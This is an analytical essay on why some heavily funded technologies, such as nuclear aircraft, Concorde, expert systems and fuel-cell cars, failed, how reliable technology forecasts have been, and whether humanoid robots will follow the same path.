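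The sample is also heavily biased towards successes, because economists listed these innovations after seeing how much they mattered. It includes insulin, nylon stockings and the jet engine. It does include the Wankel rotary engine, which most carmakers that tried it abandoned, but a nuclear bomber that never flew would probably not have been selected. A failure rate calculated from the 58 innovations would be much too low.

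### The hype cycle

Many people in the technology industry expect disappointment with a new technology to be temporary, partly because of the hype cycle, a chart that the research company Gartner introduced in 1995. On the chart, expectations rise quickly to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as early users report problems, and then climb gradually to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use. Each year Gartner publishes charts that place dozens of technologies along this curve.

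Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies on Gartner's energy charts from 2003 to 2009. They also counted news articles and internet searches for three of them: solar panels, tidal power and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and urged the company to base the chart on a mathematical model. Of the three, only solar panels have since won a broad market.

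In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's data for technologies that had followed the curve and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two papers share an author and both use Gartner's records.

For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed all of Gartner's general charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year's chart. Mullany concluded that the typical technology does not follow the hype cycle. In an explanation quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, he says people think it does because they look at technologies in use today, remember that many were once overhyped, and rarely think of the ones that disappeared.

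The Economist extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through disappointment to wide use. About six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage do not recover. Carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for the home, for example, faded after the initial excitement. Some technologies, such as cloud computing and social media, spread with little slump.

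These two estimates give a rough range for the failure rate. If they describe the same set of technologies, half of the set must have slumped, because the four in ten of those that recovered make up a fifth of the total. Out of 100 technologies, 50 slumped, and 30 of those never recovered. The Economist doesn't give a figure for how many of the other 50 caught on. The failure rate is therefore between 30 per cent, if all of them did, and 80 per cent, if none did. The Economist found that many did, so the true figure is probably well below 80 per cent.

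Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, in *Picking the ICT technology winners*, ranked 151 technologies from Gartner's charts of 2008 to 2017. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites this work as showing that most of these technologies follow the cycle. The charts can't test this, because Gartner's analysts judge where each technology belongs and must place it at one of the curve's five stages, even if it behaves quite differently. A test needs independent evidence, such as sales or the news counts that Steinert and Leifer used.

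Gartner's charts are a doubtful basis for a failure rate for other reasons too. They track expectations, so a technology can leave the chart because people stopped talking about it, analysts renamed it, or it became too ordinary to mention. Counting all of these as failures makes the rate too high. David Gerard, a critic of the chart, notes that smartphones first appeared on it in 2006, already past the trough, with no recorded peak. The charts also omit technologies that failed before Gartner noticed them, which makes the rate too low.

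The date of the count also matters. A count made in 2000 would probably have put neural networks among the technologies that never came back.

### Forecasts of growth markets

Steven Schnaars, an American marketing professor, and Conrad Berenson checked whether markets had grown as predicted. In *Growth Market Forecasting Revisited* (1986), they collected about 90 forecasts of fast-growing markets from the business press of the 1960s and 1970s and judged that slightly more than half had failed.

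In *Megamistakes* (1989), Schnaars argued that most of the mistaken forecasts were too optimistic. Forecasters had been so impressed by new technology that they did not ask whether it offered customers enough for the price. Computers were the main exception, and even bold forecasts about them often came true.

This sample is closer to what is needed, because journalists printed the forecasts before anyone knew the results. But a forecast can be wrong even when the technology succeeds, as when a magazine predicts that sales will grow tenfold and they triple. The press also prefers startling predictions, so the sample probably contains too many technologies that were promising mainly in theory. It leaves out products that grew without anyone predicting it, such as the text message. Both biases raise the measured failure rate.

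### Why the counts do not give one percentage

Averaging the results would not help, because Goldfarb and Kirsch counted crashes in share prices, The Economist counted technologies that slumped and did not recover, and Schnaars and Berenson counted missed forecasts. None of them chose technologies by how much funding they had received. Funding could raise or lower the failure rate, depending on whether most of it comes from companies or governments.

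Even with perfect records, the failure rate would depend on what counts as one technology. Carmakers tried to sell electric cars around 1900, in the 1990s, and again from 2008. Two of the three attempts failed if each counts separately, but the failure rate is zero if the electric car counts as a single technology, because it eventually succeeded. Similarly, nuclear propulsion is one success if judged by submarines alone, but two failures out of four if submarines, icebreakers, cargo ships and aircraft each count once.

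Funding thresholds cause a similar problem. A list of technologies that received at least $1 billion would include Concorde and fuel-cell cars but not *Savannah*, which cost $46.9 million. Lowering the threshold to $40 million would add *Savannah*, but also many small projects that historians know little about.

### One forecast from two starting points

Forecasters usually start by choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, and finding its base rate, the share of those cases that failed. The choice is difficult because every new technology belongs to many reference classes.

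An electric air taxi is a small battery-powered aircraft that takes off vertically. It is both a new kind of passenger aircraft, like Concorde, the airship and the tiltrotor, and a battery-electric vehicle, like the electric bicycle and the battery car. Suppose that 80 per cent of the new kinds of aircraft failed, but only 30 per cent of the battery-electric vehicles. All figures in this example are invented.

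It is easiest to add evidence to a base rate by using odds. The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success, so 80 per cent becomes 4 to 1 and 30 per cent becomes 3 to 7. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio. This is how often such evidence turns up for technologies that later fail, divided by how often it turns up for those that later succeed. The rule for combining them is:

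new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose airlines have paid deposits for air taxis. If 20 per cent of failed technologies had attracted such deposits, compared with 60 per cent of successful ones, the likelihood ratio for failure is 20/60, or one-third.

| Illustrative figures | Compared with new kinds of aircraft | Compared with battery vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of failure | 80% | 30% |
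| Odds of failure before the evidence | 4 to 1 | 3 to 7 |
| Odds after multiplying by one-third | 4 to 3 | 1 to 7 |
| Probability of failure after the evidence | 57% | 12.5% |

Two forecasters who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether the air taxi will probably fail. The odds of failure in the aircraft column are about nine times those in the other column both before and after the deposits, because both forecasters multiply their odds by the same number. Only very strong evidence would bring both probabilities close to zero. To get below a 10 per cent chance of failure, the forecaster who starts from aircraft needs evidence at least 36 times as common among successes as among failures, while the one who starts from battery vehicles needs evidence only about four times as common.

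A forecaster who can't choose between the classes can average them. Equal weights give a 55 per cent chance of failure before the deposits and 29 per cent after. Averaging is often sensible, but the forecaster still has to choose the weights, and giving aircraft three-quarters of the weight would raise the second figure to 41 per cent.

A narrower class doesn't settle the failure rate either, because its cases are more alike but fewer. For a new supersonic airliner, the closest precedents are Concorde, the Tu-144 and the Boeing 2707, which all failed. Three failures out of three do not justify forecasting a 100 per cent chance of failure. A simple correction from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving four failures out of five, or 80 per cent. But the three programmes ran at the same time and faced the same physics and much the same fuel prices.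 If they count as one case, the correction gives two failures out of three, or 67 per cent.

The forecaster must also avoid counting the same fact twice. Comparing the air taxi with battery vehicles because batteries keep getting cheaper already uses that fact, so raising the odds again for falling battery prices would overstate the air taxi's chance of commercial success.

The same evidence can mean different things in different reference classes. Airlines reserved 74 places in the queue for Concorde but bought only nine aircraft, so early commitments may be weak evidence of whether a new kind of aircraft will sell. If 50 per cent of failed aircraft had attracted deposits, compared with 60 per cent of successful ones, the likelihood ratio would be five-sixths instead of one-third. The forecaster who starts from the failure rate for aircraft would then put the chance of failure at 77 per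 cent, barely lower than before the airlines paid.

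## Could people at the time have seen the failures coming?

For each of the four technologies, some of the people who watched it develop gave warnings that proved right. These observers knew much more than the forecaster in the air-taxi example, who had only a base rate and some airline deposits to go on. But sceptics in the same decades were badly wrong about technologies that succeeded, so a correct warning is impressive only if the reasons for it were also good.

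### Nuclear aircraft and ships

In June 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission hired the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to judge whether a nuclear aircraft was possible. In September the group, known as the Lexington Project, reported that it was possible but would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion, according to *Chronological History of NEPA and GE-ANP*, a record of the American programme.

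This was a good estimate. When the government ended the programme twelve and a half years later, it had spent about half that sum, and a first flight was still years away. During those years, officials made much bolder promises.

| Date of forecast | Who made it | Expected date of flight | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1948 | Lexington Project | 1963 to 1968 | 15 to 20 |
| July 1952 | Atomic Energy Commission and Defense Department | 1956 to 1958 | 4 to 6 |
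| June 1955 | The same two agencies | about 1959, for a prototype test | 4 |
| June 1956 | General Keirn, head of the programme | 1960 | 4 |
| July 1959 | Herbert York, Pentagon research director | 1963 at the earliest | at least 4 |

The 1952 forecast and York's, seven years later, both put the first flight about four years away. A member of Congress who had kept the earlier testimony could have noticed this without knowing any reactor physics.

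Some insiders objected. In March 1953 the Air Force's scientific advisers recommended cutting the nuclear aircraft programme in half because its progress did not justify its size. The next month the National Security Council ordered it cancelled. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, called the aircraft a "shitepoke", a big marsh bird that had little body or speed but could fly. The congressional committee on atomic energy then called for a meeting with defence officials, the programme continued with less money, and by December the Air Force was asking to speed it up.

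A 15-year timetable was also a warning that the need might disappear before the technology was ready. Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt (2024), in *Failed technology management*, call overlooking this risk "future technology myopia". Their example is flying cars, which need so much automation that putting the same equipment in ordinary cars would probably relieve traffic jams sooner.

Missiles made the nuclear bomber unnecessary, but not all experts expected them to. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told the Senate in December 1945 that nobody would build an accurate 3,000-mile rocket for a very long time. The Soviet Union flew a missile further than that in 1957. Anyone who trusted Bush's forecast had a good reason to support the nuclear bomber.

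The boldest forecast for nuclear ships came from an advertiser in August 1973, three years after government auditors had published *Savannah*'s running costs. The advertisement, Maritime Reporter's *Three questions marine people ask about nuclear power* (1973), called reactors "economically superior" for large, fast ships. It estimated that a 120,000-horsepower ship would use $100 million of oil over 20 years, or $20 million of nuclear fuel. The nuclear ship would cost $19 million more to build and $17 million more to run, which leaves a saving of $44 million.

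A shipowner could have checked the oil bill of $5 million a year. At half a pound of oil per horsepower each hour, the ship would burn about 650 tons a day at full power, which would cost $13,000 at $20 a ton. At that price, it would have to run at full power for more than 380 days a year to spend $5 million. Even at $25 a ton, it would need about 300 days. If it ran at full power for 250 days a year and oil cost $20 a ton, the saving would fall to about $16 million, and 5 per cent interest on the extra building cost would take about $11 million of that. The advertiser's $19 million was also less than the government had paid for *Savannah*'s reactor, which had a sixth of the power.

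Yet the advertiser underestimated the price of oil, expecting at least $5 to $6 a barrel by 1975. After the oil shock of October 1973, oil cost about twice as much, which made a reactor look far better for a ship of this kind. The worst error was the forecast that the world would need about 500 ships of more than 100,000 horsepower by 1990, because owners responded to expensive oil by ordering slower ships, which needed less power.

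### Supersonic airliners

A British government committee reported in 1959 that airlines might buy 150 to 500 supersonic airliners. It accepted that the aircraft would at first cost more to run than slower jets, but expected better technology to close the gap. It recommended starting "without delay", since other countries might otherwise capture the market.

Many American engineers were less hopeful. The Douglas Aircraft Company warned the US Air Force that a supersonic airliner would need "virtually unlimited resources" and might never make a profit. Kelly Johnson, who ran Lockheed's workshop for secret aircraft, also had a low opinion of the idea. Lockheed still entered a design in the government's competition, but the government was going to pay most of the cost.

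Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who led President Johnson's advisory committee on the supersonic airliner, thought that only profit could justify the project and that it would clearly never make one. He also knew about the A-12, a secret spy plane that Lockheed was building for the CIA. The plane took a year and 66 flights to get from Mach 2 to Mach 3, and the CIA's director complained of unforeseen problems at every step. McNamara therefore delayed the airliner as long as he could.

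McNamara was right about profit. His worry about engineering applied to the Boeing 2707, which was meant to fly at nearly Mach 3, but much less to Concorde, whose designers had chosen Mach 2 so they could use ordinary aluminium alloys. Other critics feared that a fleet of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. No such fleet ever flew, so this concern had nothing to do with Concorde's poor sales.

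The most useful warning came from studies in the 1950s, which suggested that payload would make up 7 per cent or less of a supersonic airliner's weight and fuel about half. Concorde turned out to be 6 per cent payload and half fuel by weight. People therefore knew the main reason for its high costs before Britain and France signed their treaty. The British committee mistakenly expected progress to close the gap with slower aircraft, but better engines and lighter materials would help those aircraft too.

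### Expert systems

Among forecasts of the AI market in 1990, made only a few years ahead, the highest was six times the lowest. That disagreement was a sign that nobody knew how large the market would be, though even the lowest forecast turned out to be five times too high.

Drew McDermott of Yale University, who chaired the panel at the 1984 conference, described the "AI winter" there. (John McDermott, who wrote XCON, was also on the panel.) In Drew McDermott's worst case, within five years the American military's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan's Fifth Generation project would go nowhere, every start-up would collapse and large companies would lose interest. Popular histories often credit Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank with the prediction. Schank was on the panel, but the published transcript does not list Minsky among the speakers.

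Much of this happened, though it took closer to ten years and some of the start-ups survived. But McDermott was not predicting it, since he told the audience that he did not think it likely. He described the scenario to persuade researchers to be more careful about what they promised.

McDermott worried that expectations were too high, but that does not explain why the systems would disappoint their buyers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave a better reason that same year. He pointed out that MYCIN, if asked about a patient with cholera, would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before then. Companies later had trouble with the same brittleness, though McCarthy did not predict the cost of maintaining thousands of rules.

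Minsky's record shows that someone who gives one good warning can still be wrong in other sceptical judgments. In their 1969 book, he and Seymour Papert were right about the limits of single-layer perceptrons, but their intuitive judgment that networks with more layers would be no more useful turned out to be wrong.

### Fuel-cell cars

In 1997 Daimler-Benz planned to make 100,000 fuel-cell cars a year by 2005. General Motors later aimed to have a fuel-cell car that could compete on price by 2010. In the best year up to 2025, manufacturers worldwide sold about a fifth as many fuel-cell vehicles as Daimler-Benz had planned to make annually.

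The critics had good arguments by 2004. The engineers Ulf Bossel and Baldur Eliasson calculated that making, compressing and moving hydrogen would waste much of the energy put into it. Joseph Romm, who had supported fuel-cell research as an official at the US Department of Energy, warned in *The Hype about Hydrogen* against expecting hydrogen cars to succeed soon. A committee of the US National Academies concluded that hydrogen would probably do little to reduce oil imports or carbon emissions for 25 years.

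The history of fuel cells was also discouraging. Eisler (2008), in *Fueling Dreams of Grandeur*, argues that expectations of fuel cells always ran ahead of what researchers knew. Laboratories demonstrated cells that ran on pure hydrogen and oxygen in controlled conditions. They worked more on power, which was fairly easy to raise, than on cost and durability. Sponsors saw the demonstrations and expected cheap, long-lasting cells that could run on ordinary fuels.

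The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald hoped in 1894 that fuel cells would replace the steam engine. In 1939 another researcher, Emil Baur, remarked how strange it was that nothing had come of the work of the 1890s. American companies and government agencies invested heavily in the 1960s, but most of the companies had given up by the early 1970s.

A century of disappointment is weaker evidence than it looks, because battery cars had a similar record in 2003, having already failed twice. That year California relaxed its rules so that carmakers could build a small number of fuel-cell cars instead of many battery ones. People who doubted battery cars had reasons about as good as those of hydrogen's critics, but they were wrong. Romm, who was right about fuel cells, expected hybrids to be hydrogen's main rival and did not foresee how well pure battery cars would do.

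### Promises as tools

Public forecasts are partly attempts to change the future. An engineer who promises a working car by 2005 may attract a government grant. Other carmakers then start programmes in case the promise is true, and suppliers build parts for them. Each new participant makes the promise more believable to the next. Scholars who study this process call their field the sociology of expectations.

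The funding process makes it hard for researchers to promise less. The roboticist Hans Moravec described AI researchers of the early 1970s as caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". They had promised the American military more than they could deliver, but felt they could not promise less in their next proposal than in the last.

In the nuclear aircraft programme, a forecast could also be a request for support. In April 1954 General Keirn told Congress that the aircraft could be ready in half the scheduled time if it received high priority. In December 1958 *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union had already flown a nuclear-powered bomber. Members of Congress used the story to demand more money, although President Eisenhower said there was no reliable evidence for it, and none ever appeared.

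Two studies followed the rise and fall of hopes for fuel cells. Sjoerd Bakker, in *The car industry and the blow-out of the hydrogen hype* (2010), examined carmakers' prototypes and public statements, and treated the companies as partly responsible for the hype. Kornelia Konrad and colleagues, in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (2012), found that organisations developing fuel cells for buildings responded to what others in the field expected as well as to their own technical results.

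If promoters publish hopeful forecasts about as often for bad technologies as for good ones, such a forecast should hardly change anyone's mind. Warnings can also be attempts to influence people. McDermott wanted researchers to behave better, and opponents of the Boeing 2707 wanted Congress to stop paying for it. The reasons given for a forecast or a warning deserve more weight than the speaker's confidence.

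Forecasters also make mistakes that are not strategic. In *Failed technology futures* (2000), Frank Geels and Wim Smit reviewed old forecasts of how computers and telecommunications would change traffic. They identified seven common weaknesses and argued that grand promises naturally give way to more modest ones as a technology develops. Van der Duin's list of forecasting errors includes three of their points: forecasters are swayed by the concerns of their time, they assume that a new technology will replace the old one, and a sudden change of technical direction can invalidate their forecasts. Van der Duin and colleagues also cite the study for the point that forecasters overlook or misjudge the social changes a technology requires.

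All four errors appear in the history of these technologies. Planners expected supersonic airliners to replace slower ones, as jets had replaced propellers. Worries about oil imports made hydrogen attractive. Missiles overtook the nuclear bomber, and *Savannah*'s builders had to find out how many foreign governments would let it into port. But Geels and Smit identified the errors after the results were known. Forecasters had also assumed that the car would replace the horse, and they were right.

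### How accurate are technology forecasts?

A fairer test is to score every forecast in a large set of old ones. The best-known set comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale. The best-rated included widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation lasting months or years.

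Forecasts about computers and communications were about 80 per cent correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. Albright attributes this to the cost of computing, which was already falling steadily in 1967 and so gave forecasters a trend to follow. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly found that electronics was the only area in which extending the trends of 1966 would have underestimated change.

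Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were extremely overconfident. About 45 of the 100 innovations on their main list came true. They must have given those 100 a higher probability than the 25 innovations on their "less likely" list, for which they would accept odds of up to five to one, implying a probability of at most 83 per cent.

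Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300 forecasts by whether the event happened close to the predicted date. They allowed an error of 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1960 for 1980 succeeded if the event happened between 1974 and 1986. Of the nine features they tested, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the predicted date was clearly affected accuracy. Forecasts by experts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, while forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate about when.

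Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, including some about population and the economy. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 per cent. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, which weakens the comparison.

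Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most encouraging results, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They had ten senior US Army scientists score forecasts for about 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Forecasts about information technology scored 87 per cent on average, and those about physical equipment scored 65 per cent.

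| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Judges agreed on average that it had happened by 2000 | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | It happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 | It happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Someone had built and tested it, sold it or put it into trial use, with partial credit | 76% |

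The scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if the technology was on sale anywhere in the world, or in use even as an experiment. Forecasts of a nuclear cargo ship, a supersonic airliner and a fuel-cell car would all have earned full marks under that rule. They chose it to keep military and market conditions out of the score. This suits an army planning its research, but it does not measure commercial success. Kahn and Wiener's institute, for example, expected automated grocery and department stores. Kay notes that these were technically feasible by 1998, but people did not want them.

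Even so, scepticism is not a safe default. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change, and experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which suggests that markets are especially hard to forecast.

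*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites mobile phones and computers as successes that people underestimated. In 1977 Ken Olsen, the head of DEC, which soon became the leading showcase for expert systems, doubted that people would want computers at home, although defenders say he meant computers that would run the house. According to a widely repeated account, consultants told the telephone company AT&T in about 1980 that some 900,000 mobile phones would be in use by 2000. The United States alone had more than 100 million that year.

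### Which signs could people read in advance?

The most reliable early signs of failure were physical limits. Drag and payload set a minimum for the fuel needed per supersonic passenger, and the energy lost in making hydrogen set a minimum for its price. Engineers could calculate both before anyone built a factory. Such calculations mislead when the limit comes from a replaceable part. In 1995, a similar calculation based on lead-acid batteries would have ruled out a long-range battery car, even though lithium-ion cells were already on sale.

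A target date that keeps slipping is a weaker sign of failure. The nuclear bomber's date kept slipping and the bomber failed, but battery cars were delayed too. In 1990 California set targets for zero-emission cars to make up 2 per cent of sales in 1998 and 10 per cent in 2003. It postponed both, and battery cars passed 10 per cent about twenty years late. Repeated delays show that the promoters do not understand the remaining work, but that work may still be possible.

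Companies' spending decisions were often more informative than their statements. Boeing, for example, was unwilling to help pay for the 2707, and Concorde lacked firm orders. But private reluctance mainly shows that a product looks unprofitable at current prices, as solar panels did for decades before they became competitive.

How fast rivals would improve was much harder to foresee. The British committee could not have compared its airliner with the 747 in 1959, because Boeing did not start selling the 747 until 1966. Buyers of Lisp machines in 1984 knew that ordinary computers were getting faster, but they did not know which company would sell a cheap one that ran Lisp well. In 1962 no one could calculate how many travellers would pay extra for a supersonic seat, because that depended partly on how cheap a seat on a slower plane would become.

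## Are robots likely to follow the same path?

Some kinds of robot won broad markets long ago. Factories have used robotic arms for decades, and robot vacuum cleaners sell by the million. Commercial success is still in doubt for humanoids, which have two arms and usually two legs. Their makers hope they will eventually do most of the manual work that people do.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates robot output. Its doubling times describe the trend from 2022 to 2025.

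| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | research, marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | inspection, security |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | car and electronics factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | filming, war |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | vacuuming floors |

Four-legged robots show that a robot can become affordable quickly. Chinese makers sell them for less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges, and the simplest cost about $1,600. But a robot doesn't need hands to carry a camera through a tunnel, so the success of four-legged robots is weak evidence that a humanoid could pack boxes.

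### How soon could factories make a million humanoids a year?

Annual humanoid production would have to double about six times to grow from 16,000 to a million. That would take three years if output keeps doubling every six months, five years at the ten-month pace of four-legged robots, and more than sixteen years at the 33-month pace of drones. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether recent growth lasts. Denain and Rivière think the humanoid trend is probably anomalous, because it started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

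Growth has held up so far. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the industry directory HumanoidMegaHub. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times Epoch's figure for 2025 and implies a doubling time of about seven months.

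These counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one tracker's world total as 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports a third tracker's total of nearly 25,000. The totals may differ partly because only some counts include robots that have arms and a head but roll on wheels.

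Gears would become the tightest limit on supply. An electric motor spins fast but pushes weakly, so each major joint needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that trades speed for force. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million reducers a year of the type that suits hips and thighs. Denain and Rivière assume six per humanoid, so current output would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if no other industry bought any. Output of a second type, common in elbows, sets the same limit. Suppliers already plan to expand, and Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030. However, robots with elaborate hands could each need three times as many reducers.

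### Who buys humanoids, and what do they pay?

Researchers and entertainers are still the main customers for humanoid robots. In *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, 杨 (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of the humanoids Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. Another 19 per cent went to guiding visitors and serving in shops, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 4,000 robots, some of which are probably on trial.

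Unitree, one of the two largest makers, earns a profit from this market. The average price of its humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to about $25,000 in 2025, and research and education accounted for 73.6 per cent of its humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Other buyers mostly want the robots "for show", in shops, at tourist sites and on stage (ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026)).

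Unitree's figures allow a rough estimate of its learning rate. Humanoids brought in 1.88 per cent of its revenue in 2023, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). At that year's average price, this means it sold about five humanoids. By the end of 2025 it had sold 5,632, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Total sales therefore doubled about ten times while the price fell 72 per cent, or 12 per cent per doubling. This overstates the technical progress a little, because the company now mainly sells a smaller robot.

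If a $25,000 humanoid robot could do the job of a worker paid $50,000 a year, a factory would get its money back in six months. Factories buy so few humanoids that the robots probably cannot yet do enough of the work. Concorde, by contrast, did what its makers had promised, but at a price few would pay. If humanoids never become able to do the work, their failure will be technical rather than commercial.

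Robots built for warehouses cost much more. The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that carries plastic bins called totes. The next version will rent for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 set-up fee, or sell for about $200,000 plus yearly charges, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Including the set-up fee, a five-year rental averages $107,000 a year. As with *Savannah*'s reactor, whether this is cheap depends on how heavily the customer uses the robot.

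| Hours worked in a year | Cost per hour of human work replaced, if Digit is as fast as a person | If it is half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $54 | $107 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $27 | $54 |
| 8,000 (almost non-stop) | $13 | $27 |

If a warehouse worker costs $25 an hour including benefits, Digit roughly breaks even if it works two shifts a day at human speed. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast it works. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor's survey of the industry, reports that Agility lists three robots at a warehouse in Georgia, where the logistics company GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024. Three robots working every day for two years would have averaged about 46 totes a day each, which a person could move within an hour. The true rate may be much higher, because the total could be well above 100,000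 and some of the robots may have arrived late or stood idle.

GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company's humanoids have not yet earned a return and that he expects them to in a couple of years. GXO still plans to put Digit in two more warehouses from early 2027 (EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026)). Its repeat order is better evidence than a demonstration because GXO has watched the robot work for two years.

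Agility reports that its robot at GXO is 98 per cent accurate while working on its task. One mistake in fifty may be tolerable when the result is a misplaced tote. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Chinese factory robot did better, completing 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error. But that result is still statistically compatible with a true error rate of one in 760, or three mistakes a shift. A single day also cannot show how often the machine breaks down.

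### The money

Investors put about $3 billion into humanoid robots in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024 (State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*). If the average robot cost what Unitree's did, buyers spent only about $400 million on humanoids that year. One company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times its valuation nineteen months earlier. State of AI, an annual review of AI, had predicted that investment would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. It now says that prediction was wrong, but that its doubts about customers may still prove right.

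Agility's accounts are public because it listed on the stock market in November 2026, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. In 2025 it had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362. The company advertises more than $300 million of orders for its next robot, but all of them come from one customer with ties to Agility, and they depend on the robot meeting agreed milestones. These orders are firmer than the reservations for Concorde because there is a contract, but they are weak evidence of what an independent buyer would pay.

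China's robot makers look healthier. AgiBot, the largest, had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, about twice its total for all of 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Public money supports part of Chinese demand. Nexithon Technologies cites an HSBC analyst who attributes 30 per cent of that demand to government and private programmes and 20 per cent to exhibitions.

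### The case for doubt

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the best-known sceptic, and one of the few forecasters of robotics to mention any of the four failures. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* lists expert systems among technologies whose hype died away, along with Hyperloop, whose companies have all closed.

Brooks's first objection, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, is that companies train humanoids largely on recordings of people at work, which leave out touch. A video of a hand threading a needle does not record what the fingers feel, and people with numb fingertips find it hard to light a match even though they can see it. Brooks therefore expects most of the money spent on this training to be wasted. He predicts that through 2035 humanoids' dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands.

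Denain and Rivière offer a partial answer. Much of the work in warehouses and light manufacturing doesn't require a full human hand, and better software has sometimes made up for crude hardware. The American company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. This strengthens the case for robots in general more than for humanoids, because a gripper works just as well on an arm bolted to a bench.

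Brooks's second objection is that walking robots are dangerous to stand near. A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 90 centimetres up releases about 620 joules if it falls, about as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from six metres. A wheeled base is heavy at the bottom and stays upright when the power fails. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst has told investors that upcoming versions of Digit will be able to work alongside people (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Brooks thinks walking humanoids will need new kinds of mechanism before that is safe. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

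Brooks also argues that people confuse four speeds. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can appear within months. Even software usually takes twenty years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and reshaping the economy has taken over fifty years of large-scale use. Brooks was surprised that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket increased by 38 per cent a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, output of humanoid robots would take about thirteen years to grow from 16,000 to a million.

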